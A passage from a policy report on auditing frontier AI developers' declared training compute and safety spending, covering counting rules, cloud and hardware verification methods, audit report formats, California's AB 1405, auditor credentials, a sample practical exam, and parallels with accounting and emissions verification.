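The result also depends on the counting rule, which better measurement can't fix. The 9.6 × 10^25 figure comes from the short formula, and a broader count that included recomputation would be well over the threshold. If the law doesn't settle which count to use, an auditor can't call either choice an error. The auditor can at best give one conclusion on whether the developer followed its stated rule and a separate one on whether the model is below the threshold. Here, the conclusion about the threshold would have to be that the evidence doesn't settle it.

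For a declared figure of 5 × 10^25, even a 30% tolerance would have been fine. An auditor should therefore check how far the declared figure is from the nearest threshold before deciding how much work to do and quoting a price.

### What cloud companies can confirm

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies should keep records that regulators can use, much as banks do. Cloud companies already hold many of the records an auditor would want. For billing, they record what hardware each customer requested and for how many hours, and Heim and colleagues consider this information very hard or impossible for the customer to falsify. They also collect data on power consumption and network traffic to keep their clusters healthy, and some record how heavily each machine is used. They don't normally see the customer's code or data.

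These records show a customer's total computation on a cluster, which is the most that any single run by that customer could have used there. An auditor can rule out a large run on the cluster if the total is low, but a high total shows only that such a run was possible.

A developer could also split its training between several cloud companies, or between several accounts, so that none of the companies sees enough computation to be suspicious. Heim and colleagues compare this to dividing a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a report. They therefore suggest that cloud companies record the rate of computation available to a customer as well as the total. An auditor with access to the developer's ledger could more easily add the pieces together, because the ledger records payments to all the cloud companies.

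The larger weakness is that some developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. An invoice from one division of a company to another isn't independent evidence. Heim and colleagues want the same obligations to apply to computing a company provides to itself, but an auditor would still need an outside record, such as the chip maker's delivery notes or the electricity supplier's bills.

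### Technical checks, demonstrated and proposed

Like Erben and colleagues, Baker and colleagues separate checking declared runs from finding undeclared ones, but they divide the second task in two. A verifier has to account for the use of known data centres and look for undeclared ones. They point out that a cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest.

The working paper deals with agreements between rival states, where a government might be helping to hide the computing. The technical problems are much the same for an auditor of a private company, but the job is easier because courts can order the company to hand over records and employees can go to the police.

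One of them is that nobody can tell how fast a chip is doing arithmetic from its power use alone, because power use also depends on the type of work, the temperature and which numbers the chip is multiplying. The simplest method that Baker and colleagues propose avoids measuring that speed. The verifier counts the hours when chips were active, calculates how many of those hours the declared work would have needed if run efficiently, and asks about the remaining hours.

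For the invented run, the number of unexplained GPU-hours depends heavily on the utilisation the verifier assumes. At 40%, 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP needs 67.4 million GPU-hours, which leaves 1.7 million of the 69.1 million in the log unexplained. At 50%, it needs only 53.9 million, and more than a fifth of the logged hours are unexplained. The verifier has reason to assume a high figure, because a developer that trained more efficiently than expected could use the spare hours for something else. But an honest developer with ordinary efficiency would then fail the test. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false alarms, and suggest estimating the utilisation developers can achieve in practice, and even helping them reach it.

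The available checks differ a lot in how far anyone has tested them.

| Check | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours from billing records | In everyday commercial use |
| Counters built into chips | Exist now, though reading them may need the maker's software |
| Identifying the type of job from hardware data | About 95% accurate in research tests |
| Testing a model without revealing it to the tester | Tried in a pilot, for safety tests rather than compute totals |
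| Repeating part of a training run | Proposed, with no reliable defence yet against faked code or data |
| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | Proposed, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Accounting for all computation with power sensors | Proposed, with the measurement problems unsolved |

The 95% figure comes from work described by Heim and colleagues, in which software learned to identify ten kinds of AI model from the behaviour of the chips. They warn against expecting the same result in a commercial data centre. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to disguise anything. Even if the software were as accurate there, one wrong answer in twenty would be too many for a system that reports companies to a regulator.

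The pilot used confidential computing, a set of chip features that let two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK's AI Security Institute used it for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Confidential computing could eventually let an auditor confirm a token count without seeing the tokens, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

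Repeating part of a training run may be the most promising of the proposals for an ordinary audit, because auditors already repeat their clients' calculations. The auditor would take one checkpoint, run the next few hundred steps from the recorded data, and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint. On most AI chips it wouldn't match exactly, because the chips don't always add numbers in the same order and the rounding errors differ, so the auditor would have to allow for small differences. Google has avoided the problem at least once, by training its first Gemini model on computers that give the same result every time.

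All of these assessments date from 2024 and 2025, and Baker and colleagues' paper had not been formally peer reviewed. Baker and colleagues conclude that it will probably be possible to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. For now, an auditor would have to rely mainly on invoices, logs, counters and people.

### The records behind a safety budget

A safety-spending figure involves the same claims, but the likely error is overstatement, because a company that wants to look careful will include too much. The auditor should therefore start with the declared items and trace each one back to a payslip, an invoice or a job.

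The third invented developer declared $0.2 billion for alignment research, with $0.15 billion for pay and $0.05 billion for computing. An auditor could use payroll records to confirm that the researchers exist and what they earned, but would need timesheets, project records or the researchers' code to confirm what they worked on. The $0.05 billion for computing would buy 25 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour. If the developer's workload log, of the kind that Dean and Larsen propose, lists only 15 million GPU-hours under alignment projects, the developer has either charged those projects $3.33 an hour or included work that belongs elsewhere.

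The dates of a safety budget are easier to define than those of a training run, because a budget normally covers a financial year. The auditor would check that December's computing, which the cloud company bills in January, is counted in the right year, and that a multi-year chip contract isn't all counted in the first. These checks don't help much in deciding whether the work was about safety, which is the hardest question, because the ledger records only who received the money and, at best, the name of the project.

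### What the developer and the auditor should keep

The most useful document would be a basis-of-preparation note attached to the figure, a page or two in which the developer explains how it calculated the total. For the invented run, the developer would state that the total comes from the short formula and excludes recomputation, the comparison of tokens, and abandoned runs. It would also list the clusters and dates, say how it treated synthetic data, and describe anything it had to estimate. Two auditors with the same note should get nearly the same total.

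The auditor's working papers must let another experienced auditor, with no earlier connection to the job, follow what the first one did and why. For the 2.9 million missing hours, the auditor would need to keep the reconciliation, the repair records, and a note of who supplied each document and any explanations the auditor rejected.

California has now written some of this into law. The text of AB 1405, which the governor signed in September 2026, is available on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It requires the report on a "covered AI audit" to include:

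- the scope and objectives of the audit
- its results, with the documentation needed to show what they rest on
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company has put in place and followed its internal safety standards, as far as these are within the audit's scope
- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access
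- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law

The item on limitations suits compute audits well, because an auditor who saw only one cluster would have to disclose that. The auditor must keep everything it gave the company, and the documentation behind its results, for at least ten years. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on report contents by following their own professional standards, as long as the report covers the required subject matter.

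It isn't clear that the law would apply to an audit of a compute total. It covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The system that tracks whether a developer has passed 10^26 operations might qualify, but the total itself is not a control or a process. The annual audits in Illinois's SB 315 are similar in that an independent third party examines the developer's compliance with the act, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes.

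The ten-year rule also applies to the auditor, not the developer. If the developer deletes its scheduler logs after a year, the auditor's extracts may be all that remains. Storage costs are a poor excuse for deleting the logs. Job logs take far less space than the text that passes through a large model, and Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping even that text would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

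In Europe, the developer must keep technical documentation and update it. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the contents, which largely match the code of practice's form and include compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. Developers that sign the code also agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. If the developer doesn't know the energy consumption, the Act lets it estimate the figure from the computing resources used. An auditor couldn't then use energy as an independent check on compute, because the developer would have calculated one from the other.

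The working papers for the invented run would contain the model's size, the amount of training data and the efficiency of the cluster, details that would be useful to a second auditor but also to a thief or a competitor. An auditor could inspect the most sensitive records at the developer's offices and take away only totals and digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anybody alters the file. A later auditor could check a file against its fingerprint only if the developer still had the original. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have restricted auditors' disclosure of confidential information. The enacted text doesn't appear to include that restriction, so developers would have to rely on contracts, trade-secret law and, for accountants, professional rules.

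### Two reports on the same run

Suppose the invented developer asks for limited assurance, the weaker of the two kinds of conclusion. In outline, the practitioner might write:

> The developer states that training its model used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, calculated by the rule in the attached note. The practitioner questioned staff, compared the cloud invoices with the scheduler log and recalculated the total. This is much less work than reasonable assurance requires. The practitioner treated an error of more than 5% as material. Nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest an error of that size under the stated rule. This conclusion covers only the clusters listed in the note and does not address whether the model exceeds any legal threshold.

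A reader can infer that a competent outsider decided which checks on the figure were worth making and found no sign of a large error. That helps someone who wants to know roughly how big the run was, but it doesn't establish that the total is below 10^26. Without the last sentence, many readers would assume that it does.

An agreed-upon procedures report follows different rules, set out in *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) by the IAASB, the international body that sets auditing standards. The client must acknowledge that the agreed checks suit the purpose, and the practitioner must describe each check and its factual result unambiguously. The standard covers non-financial subjects, so it could apply to a training run.

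| Procedure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Obtain invoices from the cloud company and add up the GPU-hours | 72.0 million |
| Add up the GPU-hours in the scheduler log | 69.1 million, which is 2.9 million (4.0%) less |
| Match the difference to repair, power and test records | 2.6 million matched, 0.3 million not matched |
| Multiply parameters in the final checkpoint by tokens in the training log and by six | 9.6 × 10^25, as declared |
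| Compare the parameters before and after the 40 largest jobs labelled as tests | No change in 39, a change in one job of 20,000 GPU-hours |

This reader gets the gap, the unmatched hours and the mislabelled job, none of which appears in the limited-assurance conclusion. A regulator could use them to work out its own upper limit for the run. But no one has told the regulator whether these five checks were the right ones or whether one mislabelled job in 40 is a bad sign. The regulator also can't assume the smaller test jobs have the same error rate, because the practitioner chose the largest ones rather than a random sample.

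The practitioner must also refuse the engagement if the agreed checks are plainly unsuitable for its purpose. This makes it harder for a developer to order a list of trivial checks and call the result verification, but the protection is limited because the client still helps to choose the checks. The practitioner also might not have to be independent of the developer. IRBA's *ISRS 4400 Revised Agreed Upon Procedures Engagements*, a summary from South Africa's audit regulator, notes that the report must disclose whether independence rules apply, and that practitioners have guidance on when to restrict who may use the report.

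A procedures report would also be an awkward fit for AB 1405, which calls for an assessment of whether the company followed its own safety standards and what would fix any deficiencies. Both require judgement, but the international standard keeps opinions and recommendations out of the findings.

For a run far from any threshold, limited assurance is probably the better choice, since the reader wants a judgement and small errors don't matter. For the invented run, the list of findings is more useful. The regulator needs to see that 0.3 million GPU-hours remain unexplained and that the total depends on the short formula, because either fact could affect its decision.

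## What must the auditor know, and do existing credentials test it?

Tracing 72 million GPU-hours through invoices, repair records and a scheduler log takes several kinds of expertise. An accountant knows how to test evidence but may not know what a chip's counters measure. Data-centre engineers understand the counters, though they may have no experience checking who could have edited the log. The audit also needs someone who knows how developers train models well enough to notice when a stage of training is missing from the records.

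### What the work requires

| Part of the work | What it takes | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating training compute | Both formulas, number formats, active parameters, the meanings of "utilisation" | Everyone the basics, one person in depth |
| Reading scheduler and cluster data | How jobs start, fail and restart, and how to search millions of records | One person |
| Noticing a missing training stage | How developers currently train models | One person |
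| Judging whether a project is safety work | AI research and the classification rule | Two people, working separately |
| Cost accounting | Overhead, joint costs, depreciation, contract periods | One person |
| Sampling and evidence | Which records to trust, and how many to test | Everyone the basics, one person to design samples |
| Information security | Protecting the developer's secrets, and testing who can alter its logs | Everyone the first, one person the second |
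| Professional scepticism | Questioning explanations, including plausible ones | Everyone |

A lead auditor, a data-centre engineer, a researcher who has trained large models, a cost accountant and a security specialist could together cover most of the required knowledge. Auditing safety spending would require a second researcher, so that two people could classify the projects independently. If the audit covered only training compute, the accountant would mainly search the ledger for spending on undisclosed clusters.

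Everyone needs the basics of the calculation because a small misunderstanding can make the result badly wrong, even when the rest of the work is careful. Suppose an accountant put the 97% "GPU utilisation" from the developer's monitoring screen into the chip-based formula, not realising that it only shows how often the chips were busy. The result for the invented run would be about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, when the true total at 40% utilisation is 1.03 × 10^26, and checking the invoices again wouldn't reveal the mistake.

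Noticing that a log omits a stage of training is probably the hardest skill to learn from a textbook. A log of pre-training jobs can look complete on its own. The auditor has to know that a model that reasons at length before answering was probably trained with reinforcement learning, and ask where those jobs are. If the model accepts texts of 131,000 tokens but every logged job used texts of 8,000, a later stage of training on long texts may be missing. If the first checkpoint in the log already predicts text well, the log omits earlier training. This knowledge goes out of date quickly because developers keep changing how they train models.

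Professional scepticism means neither assuming that the client is dishonest nor accepting an answer because it sounds reasonable. Everyone on the team needs it, not just the lead auditor. If only the engineer understands the counters and the engineer accepts the developer's explanation of a gap in them, nobody else will catch the problem.

### Relying on a specialist

Audit standards allow for teams like this. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general international standard for bodies that certify management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run some part of its work. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces much of its text. Under the standard, technical experts may add to the auditors' knowledge, but an auditor must direct their work and they can't act as auditors.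 Experts from outside the certification body must sign an agreement on confidentiality and impartiality, and must disclose any past or present relationship with the client.

The international standards for auditing company accounts also hold the auditor solely responsible for the opinion, even when the auditor relies on a specialist. The auditor has to consider whether the specialist is competent and objective, and whether the specialist's methods, assumptions and data make sense.

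For that, the lead auditor has to know which questions to ask. Suppose the engineer reports that the invented run had 39% utilisation. Applied to the 69.1 million GPU-hours in the scheduler log, this gives 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, exactly what the developer declared. If the engineer worked out the 39% from the number of tokens processed per second, the match is circular and doesn't independently confirm the declared figure. The lead auditor therefore needs to ask whether the 39% came from the chips' counters, but doesn't need to be able to read those counters.

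The lead auditor should also ask specialists in AI research which words of the rule in force support their classifications of research. A researcher who has spent years studying the inner workings of models may think of all such research as safety work, even if the rule counts some of it as capabilities work.

A specialist who is both independent and up to date may be hard to find. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises a two-year gap as a way to reduce the conflict of interest when somebody has advised a client on its management system. Applying the same gap to a developer's former employees would make them more independent, but their knowledge of how the company trains models could be badly out of date by the end of it.

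### What the existing credentials cover

Five credentials are plausible starting points. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure information systems, offers the Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) and the newer Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers the AI Governance Professional (AIGP). Several companies certify lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The table uses the version from PECB, which certifies people in many fields. The fifth credential is the US certified public accountant (CPA) licence.

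| Credential | Entry and experience | Examination | Upkeep | Compute measurement or safety spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA | An active CISA, or another listed accounting or audit qualification with an IT focus | 90 questions on AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques | 10 hours of AI training a year, and the entry qualification | Neither; closest is evidence and sampling |
| AIGP | None | AI governance, laws and standards | Continuing education | Neither; closest is AI law |
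| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor (PECB) | 5 years' work, including 2 in AI management systems, and 300 hours of auditing them | 7 subject areas, from AI concepts to running an audit programme | Annual fee and renewal | Neither; closest is materiality |
| CPA | Set by each state | Auditing, financial reporting, tax and one chosen specialism | Set by each state | Neither; closest is cost accounting |
| CISA | 5 years in information systems audit, control or security | 150 questions on auditing, governance, development, operations and security | 120 hours of training over 3 years | Neither; closest is job scheduling and logs |

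The CISA is the credential closest to a compute auditor's work. The exam outline in ISACA's *What is covered on the CISA exam?* includes job scheduling, log management, asset management, capacity, cloud systems, sampling and evidence collection. It also includes shadow IT (systems that staff use without the IT department's knowledge). Looking for shadow IT is good preparation for looking for a cluster that a developer didn't declare. But the outline doesn't include operation counts, chip utilisation or how to divide a research budget.

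The AAIA is more specific to AI but further from the compute auditor's task. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, the exam is 46% AI operations, 33% governance and risk, and 21% audit tools and techniques (about 19 of the 90 questions). The listed tasks include evaluating privacy, bias, suppliers, the effect on jobs and whether an AI system suits the business. Most of these matter to a company that has bought or built an AI system for its own use. One task covers reporting AI metrics, which could in principle include training compute, but the syllabus doesn't list it.

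PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* covers how to judge materiality, choose a level of assurance and spot situations that would discredit an auditor. These skills would be useful in a compute audit, but the handbook's technical content only explains what machine learning and neural networks are. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* page lists a demanding requirement of 300 audit hours, but candidates spend those hours auditing management systems.

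The AIGP is the easiest credential to pursue. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study, and Training Camp's *What is AIGP*, a course seller's guide, lists the EU AI Act among its subjects. A holder may well know why 10^25 FLOP matters without being able to calculate a model's training compute. The CPA exam tests the accounting that a safety budget requires, but not how to tell safety research from capabilities research.

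A person could hold all five credentials and still not know how to convert GPU-hours to FLOP. This is understandable, because issuers usually build exams around existing jobs. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* describes a panel that derived the exam's subjects from the main skills each job requires and from survey results. Hardly anyone audits training compute for a living, so there would be few practitioners to survey.

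Continuing training would matter more for compute auditors than for most auditors, because the rules for counting compute can change within months. ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?* sets a minimum of ten hours of training a year, all on AI, but a holder could spend all ten on privacy or bias. A compute credential would need to require some training on the current counting rules.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

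ISO/IEC 42006 applies to organisations that certify AI management systems, not to the developers they certify. Its publisher, ISO (2025), describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1. The standard separates what each auditor must know from what the team can share, since one person may not have all the necessary skills.

Each auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems, auditing principles, and how to monitor and measure an AI management system. Only the team as a whole needs knowledge of the technical aspects of the work under audit, algorithms, risk assessment, data quality and software development. The same division would suit compute audits fairly well if every auditor also had to know the basic compute calculation.

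The standard also sets minimum experience. As NABCB reproduces it, an auditor needs:

- education equivalent to university level
- four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that includes auditing AI management systems
- ten days of auditing management systems, or three such audits, within the last five years

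Team leaders need more audit experience. Because the standard is new, they may count three information-security audits in place of three audits of AI management systems during a transition period. The certification body must also have a competent evaluator watch new auditors at work, which is probably a better test of scepticism than any written question.

Several rules protect the auditor's independence. A certification body can't carry out its clients' internal audits, outsource the certification audit, or advise clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Before the audit, the client must report any information it won't show, such as source code or raw data. The audit goes ahead only if the certification body decides it can do an adequate job without that information. The same rule would help a compute auditor who was refused the scheduler log.

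Auditors under this system check whether the developer has suitable procedures and whether those procedures work, but a certificate doesn't verify any number. Suppose a developer has a written procedure for calculating training compute, trains its staff in it and has a manager sign off every total. If the procedure mixes up the chips' 8-bit and 16-bit peak rates, every total could be half what it should be even though everyone follows the procedure. A good auditor might notice, but the listed audit objectives don't include recalculating the total.

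The timing is also a poor fit, because certification runs in three-year cycles with a surveillance audit each year, and a 60-day training run could start and finish between two visits. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a certification audit is not an audit of legal compliance. So a developer couldn't properly use the certificate to show that a model stayed below 10^26 operations. The certificate might still give a compute auditor some evidence about who can alter the log if the certified system includes the scheduler.

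### A practical examination

The AAIA and CISA exams consist of multiple-choice questions, according to Digicomp's *Advanced in AI Audit™ (AAIA™)* and Training Camp's *What is CISA*. Such questions can test whether a candidate knows what utilisation means, but they are less suited to testing whether the candidate would spot a wrong figure in a folder of records. A more practical test is feasible, since the CPA exam includes simulations in which candidates work from documents. No issuer appears to offer such a test for compute or safety spending. The outline below is only an illustration.

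#### Recalculating a run

Candidates receive a training configuration, a scheduler log, chip-counter readings, a screenshot of the monitoring software and Nvidia's headline specifications for the H100. The dense model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. The run used 20,000 H100s for 45 days, or 21.6 million GPU-hours, and the counters show 41% utilisation of peak 16-bit throughput.

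| Candidate's answer | What the candidate did |
|---|---|
| 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Correctly used parameters and tokens |
| 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Correctly used GPU-hours and the counters |
| 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation |
| 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Used the headline peak, which assumes the chip skips half the parameters |
| 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Used the 96% "GPU utilisation" on the screenshot |

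Candidates would have to calculate the total both ways and suggest why the answers differ, for example because the chips recomputed some intermediate results. An examiner could identify most mistakes from the answer alone, so this part would be quick to mark.

#### Finding an omitted stage

The developer in the second exercise declares 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the same run. The cloud invoices cover 24 million GPU-hours, 2.4 million more than the log. The last checkpoint in the log doesn't match the model the developer released, and the release notes describe rewarding the model for correct answers to math problems.

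A good candidate would conclude that the log probably leaves out reinforcement learning, then calculate how much compute it could have added. At the chips' peak rate, 2.4 million GPU-hours would add 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 27% of the declared total. That is within the Commission's 30% margin, so a candidate who only checked whether the total was roughly right would miss the omission. The candidate should also list the records needed to determine whether reinforcement learning was left out.

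Some candidates should get a complete set of records with a few harmless discrepancies. Otherwise, somebody who always reported a missing stage would pass.

#### Classifying projects

Candidates would then classify about 20 research projects as safety or capabilities work under two written rules. The first resembles Dean and Larsen's, which counts a project as capabilities work if it benefits capabilities at all. The second resembles Anthropic's, which classifies a project by whichever benefit is larger and counts ties as capabilities work.

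| Project | Any benefit to capabilities | Larger benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon | Not capabilities | Safety |
| Detecting deception from a model's internal workings, which also reveals a few causes of wrong answers | Capabilities | Safety |
| Training a model to follow instructions | Capabilities | Depends on how large each benefit is |
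| Forecasting a data centre's electricity demand | Not capabilities, though not safety either | Capabilities, if no benefit to either is a tie |

For borderline projects, most of the marks would go to the written justification. The candidate should cite the relevant part of the rule, identify evidence in the project file and say what further evidence would change the answer. The last project is included because the second rule, read literally, gives a silly result for it. A careful auditor would report this to whoever wrote the rule instead of quietly deciding what the rule ought to mean.

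### Would the examiners agree?

The first two exercises have right answers. The third could be graded only against the examiners' own judgement, so the issuer should first find out whether examiners agree with each other. It could have several experienced people separately classify the same projects, using the same rule and the same files, and compare the results.

The percentage of matching answers can be misleading. Suppose two examiners classify 100 projects, and each calls 80 of them capabilities and 20 safety. If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 68. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

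kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the examiners agree on 84 projects, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Each examiner called 20 projects safety, but only 12 of those are the same. If all the projects used equal amounts of compute, both examiners would report a safety share of 20%, and a reader comparing the two percentages couldn't tell that the examiners had classified some projects differently.

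The issuer should therefore measure both agreement on individual projects and how much the disagreements would change the published share. A dispute over one project that uses 5% of a company's compute matters more than disputes over ten tiny projects.

Low agreement could mean that the rule is vague, the files lack information, or the examiners need training. The issuer could discuss the disputed cases with them, revise the rule and test it on new projects. If agreement stayed low, a pass would mostly show that the candidate thinks like a particular examiner, and the issuer should drop that part of the exam. High agreement would show that people can apply the rule consistently, but not that the rule measures safety work well. Examiners who had all worked at the same company might share mistaken assumptions.

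No published study appears to have measured this kind of agreement for AI safety projects. Such a study would be fairly cheap, and a few developers could supply enough real projects with confidential details removed. Certifying people in measuring compute is well justified, but until someone does this study, certifying them in classifying safety spending has little basis.

### Too few auditors, or too many certificates

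Most of the evidence on the supply of AI auditors is expert opinion from 2024, before the main legal duties on frontier developers took effect. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, say that demand far exceeds the number of qualified people. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications and technology policy, reached a similar conclusion and cited Anthropic's observation that talent is concentrated in private AI companies. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) finds too few experts who understand both AI and certification. None of these sources appears to count the people who could audit training compute.

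The shortage may be narrower than these accounts suggest. More than 200,000 people have earned the CISA since 1978, so there is no obvious lack of people who can examine logs and evidence. Compute audits would also need few people. If 15 developers each had one large run a year to audit, and each audit took five people, there would be 75 places to fill, and fewer people could fill them if teams worked for several developers. The scarce people are those who have trained very large models and don't depend on a developer for their income.

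The market for certifying auditors of AI training compute and safety spending is small, so companies have little reason to create a good exam. The Schwartz Reisman Institute argues that certifiers invest only when they expect enough demand, and that they can't know what to look for until governments set the objectives. Broad AI credentials have a much larger market, which may be why several already exist.

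Faveri and colleagues worry that competition between those credentials will lower standards. Issuers earn money from each candidate, and candidates may prefer whichever certificate is quicker and cheaper, so issuers could be tempted to reduce their training and oversight. Entry requirements do vary. PECB requires 300 hours of audit experience for its lead auditors, while the *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap* from GSDC, another issuer, describes internal auditing experience as "a bonus, not mandatory". But GSDC's roadmap covers new auditors as well as lead auditors, and a difference between two issuers doesn't show that either has lowered its standards. Showing that would take several years of pass rates, or evidence that holders of the easier certificate do worse audits.

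Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials, but the NTIA warns that concentrated or demanding credentials could artificially restrict the supply of evaluators and raise costs. It suggests that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on quality. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. This requirement doesn't test competence, and it could make it hard for a small specialist firm to take on a leading AI developer.

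For compute audits, a practical exam open to anyone would answer much of this objection. An engineer with no accounting qualification could pass the calculation exercise and join a team as a specialist, while the lead auditor would also need audit experience. Publishing the exercises and model answers after each sitting would let regulators and developers see what the certificate tests and whether the issuer has made the exam easier.

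## What does certification in accounting require, and does it improve audits?

A practical exam would show that somebody can calculate training compute and spot a gap in a set of records, but not whether they would still work carefully two years later for a client who wants a quick signature. In the US, a certified public accountant (CPA) needs a degree, supervised experience and a state licence as well as a pass in the exam. Other accountants or a federal regulator then review an accounting firm's audits, and the authorities can take away the right to perform them.

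### Getting and keeping a licence

Each state writes its own licensing rules, but most draw on a model law that the AICPA (the accountants' professional association) and NASBA (the association of state licensing boards) jointly own. For decades, the usual route required 150 credit hours of university study, about a year more than a bachelor's degree. In May 2025, the AICPA (2025) announced that both organizations had approved a route that replaces the extra study with a second year of work. *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility* (Liger-Burton, 2025) describes the three routes now in the model law, all of which require passing the CPA exam.

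| Route | Education | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate | Graduate degree in accounting | 1 year |
| 150-hour | Bachelor's degree in accounting and 30 more credit hours | 1 year |
| New in 2025 | Bachelor's degree with a concentration in accounting | 2 years |

The new route is in the ninth edition of the model law, released in July 2025 (OSCPA, *Ninth Edition of Uniform Accountancy Act Released*, 2025), but it applies only in states that adopt it. By June 2026, about 43 states had passed such laws or changed their rules, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths*. Maryland's law took effect on 1 October 2026 (Hagy, *Maryland signs alternative CPA pathway bill into law*, 2026). North Carolina's took effect on 1 January and requires candidates on this route to spend the two years under the direct supervision of a licensed CPA (North Carolina General Assembly, *Accounting Workforce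 Development Act*, 2025).

The exam has four sections of four hours each, one of which is a specialism that the candidate chooses. Of the three options, information systems and controls would best suit a future compute auditor, since the other two go further into reporting or tax.

Supervised experience teaches what an exam can't easily reproduce. A trainee requests documents, receives incomplete answers, and turns in work that a senior colleague sends back because it doesn't support the conclusion. People who haven't qualified yet do much of the routine testing in a large audit, so firms can train them on real clients.

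Licensed accountants must keep studying, typically for about 40 hours a year, and follow ethics rules. Auditors may not own shares in a client, for example, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand the role to another partner after five years, though the company may keep the same audit firm.

Required training doesn't guarantee honesty. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Ernst & Young (EY) $100 million because some of its audit staff had cheated on continuing education courses and on the ethics exams that CPAs must take, and because the firm had misled investigators. Training records would have shown that the staff who cheated had completed their training.

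### Reviewing work and withdrawing permission

Before an audit firm signs its opinion on a listed company, a second partner, or someone equally qualified from outside the firm, must review the audit's main judgements. Outsiders may also inspect the audit afterwards. For audits of private companies, this usually happens through peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of the firm's work about every three years and grades it pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail.

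The PCAOB is the federal overseer of audits of listed companies. It says its staff review parts of selected audits and evaluate the firm's quality control. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. They focus on whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, so they read the working papers. An audit can fail inspection even if its opinion was correct, if nothing in the file supports that opinion.

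The PCAOB can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration. State boards can suspend or revoke a licence, and the SEC can stop an accountant from working on the filings it regulates. The SEC did this in 2024 to BF Borgers, a firm with hundreds of listed clients. According to the SEC, the firm did not follow audit standards in work affecting more than 1,500 filings, and its staff copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm was registered with the PCAOB and its owner held a CPA licence throughout. Investors had relied on the firm's audits for years before the SEC acted.

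Registration itself is weak evidence of competence. As the title of Accounting Today's *Most PCAOB registered firms didn't do audits* indicates, a firm can be registered without practising. In November 2026, the PCAOB warned 97 registered firms that it would withdraw their registration, mostly as an administrative cleanup. Under an earlier amendment, if a firm files no annual reports and pays no fees for two consecutive years, the PCAOB can treat this as a request to withdraw.

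### The closest physical parallel

Besides financial accounts, auditors check carbon dioxide emissions, a physical quantity that companies usually calculate from records, as they do training compute. A power station's operator can estimate its emissions by multiplying the fuel it burned by an emission factor, the amount of carbon dioxide released per unit of fuel. For example, burning gas with a heat content of 10 trillion British thermal units (Btu) releases about 531,000 tonnes, at the US government's standard factor of 53.06 kilograms per million Btu. A verifier can check the amount of fuel against the supplier's invoices, much as a compute auditor would check GPU-hours against the cloud company's invoices.

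The emission factor corresponds to peak rate and utilisation in the compute calculation, but is much easier to check. Governments publish factors for common fuels, and natural gas from one pipeline releases about as much carbon dioxide per unit of heat as gas from another. Utilisation varies much more than that between training runs.

California has required independent verification of large emitters' reports since the early years of its reporting programme. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) accredits individual verifiers and the companies they work for, which it calls verification bodies. CARB's *MRR Verification Training FAQ* says that CARB checks an individual applicant's education and professional experience, then trains the applicant in its own rules and sets an exam at the end. CARB doesn't recognise accreditation from other programmes. Lead verifiers need more experience, and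 verifiers of some industries need further qualifications. CARB names lead verifiers by formal order, as in *Executive Order H-24-145*.

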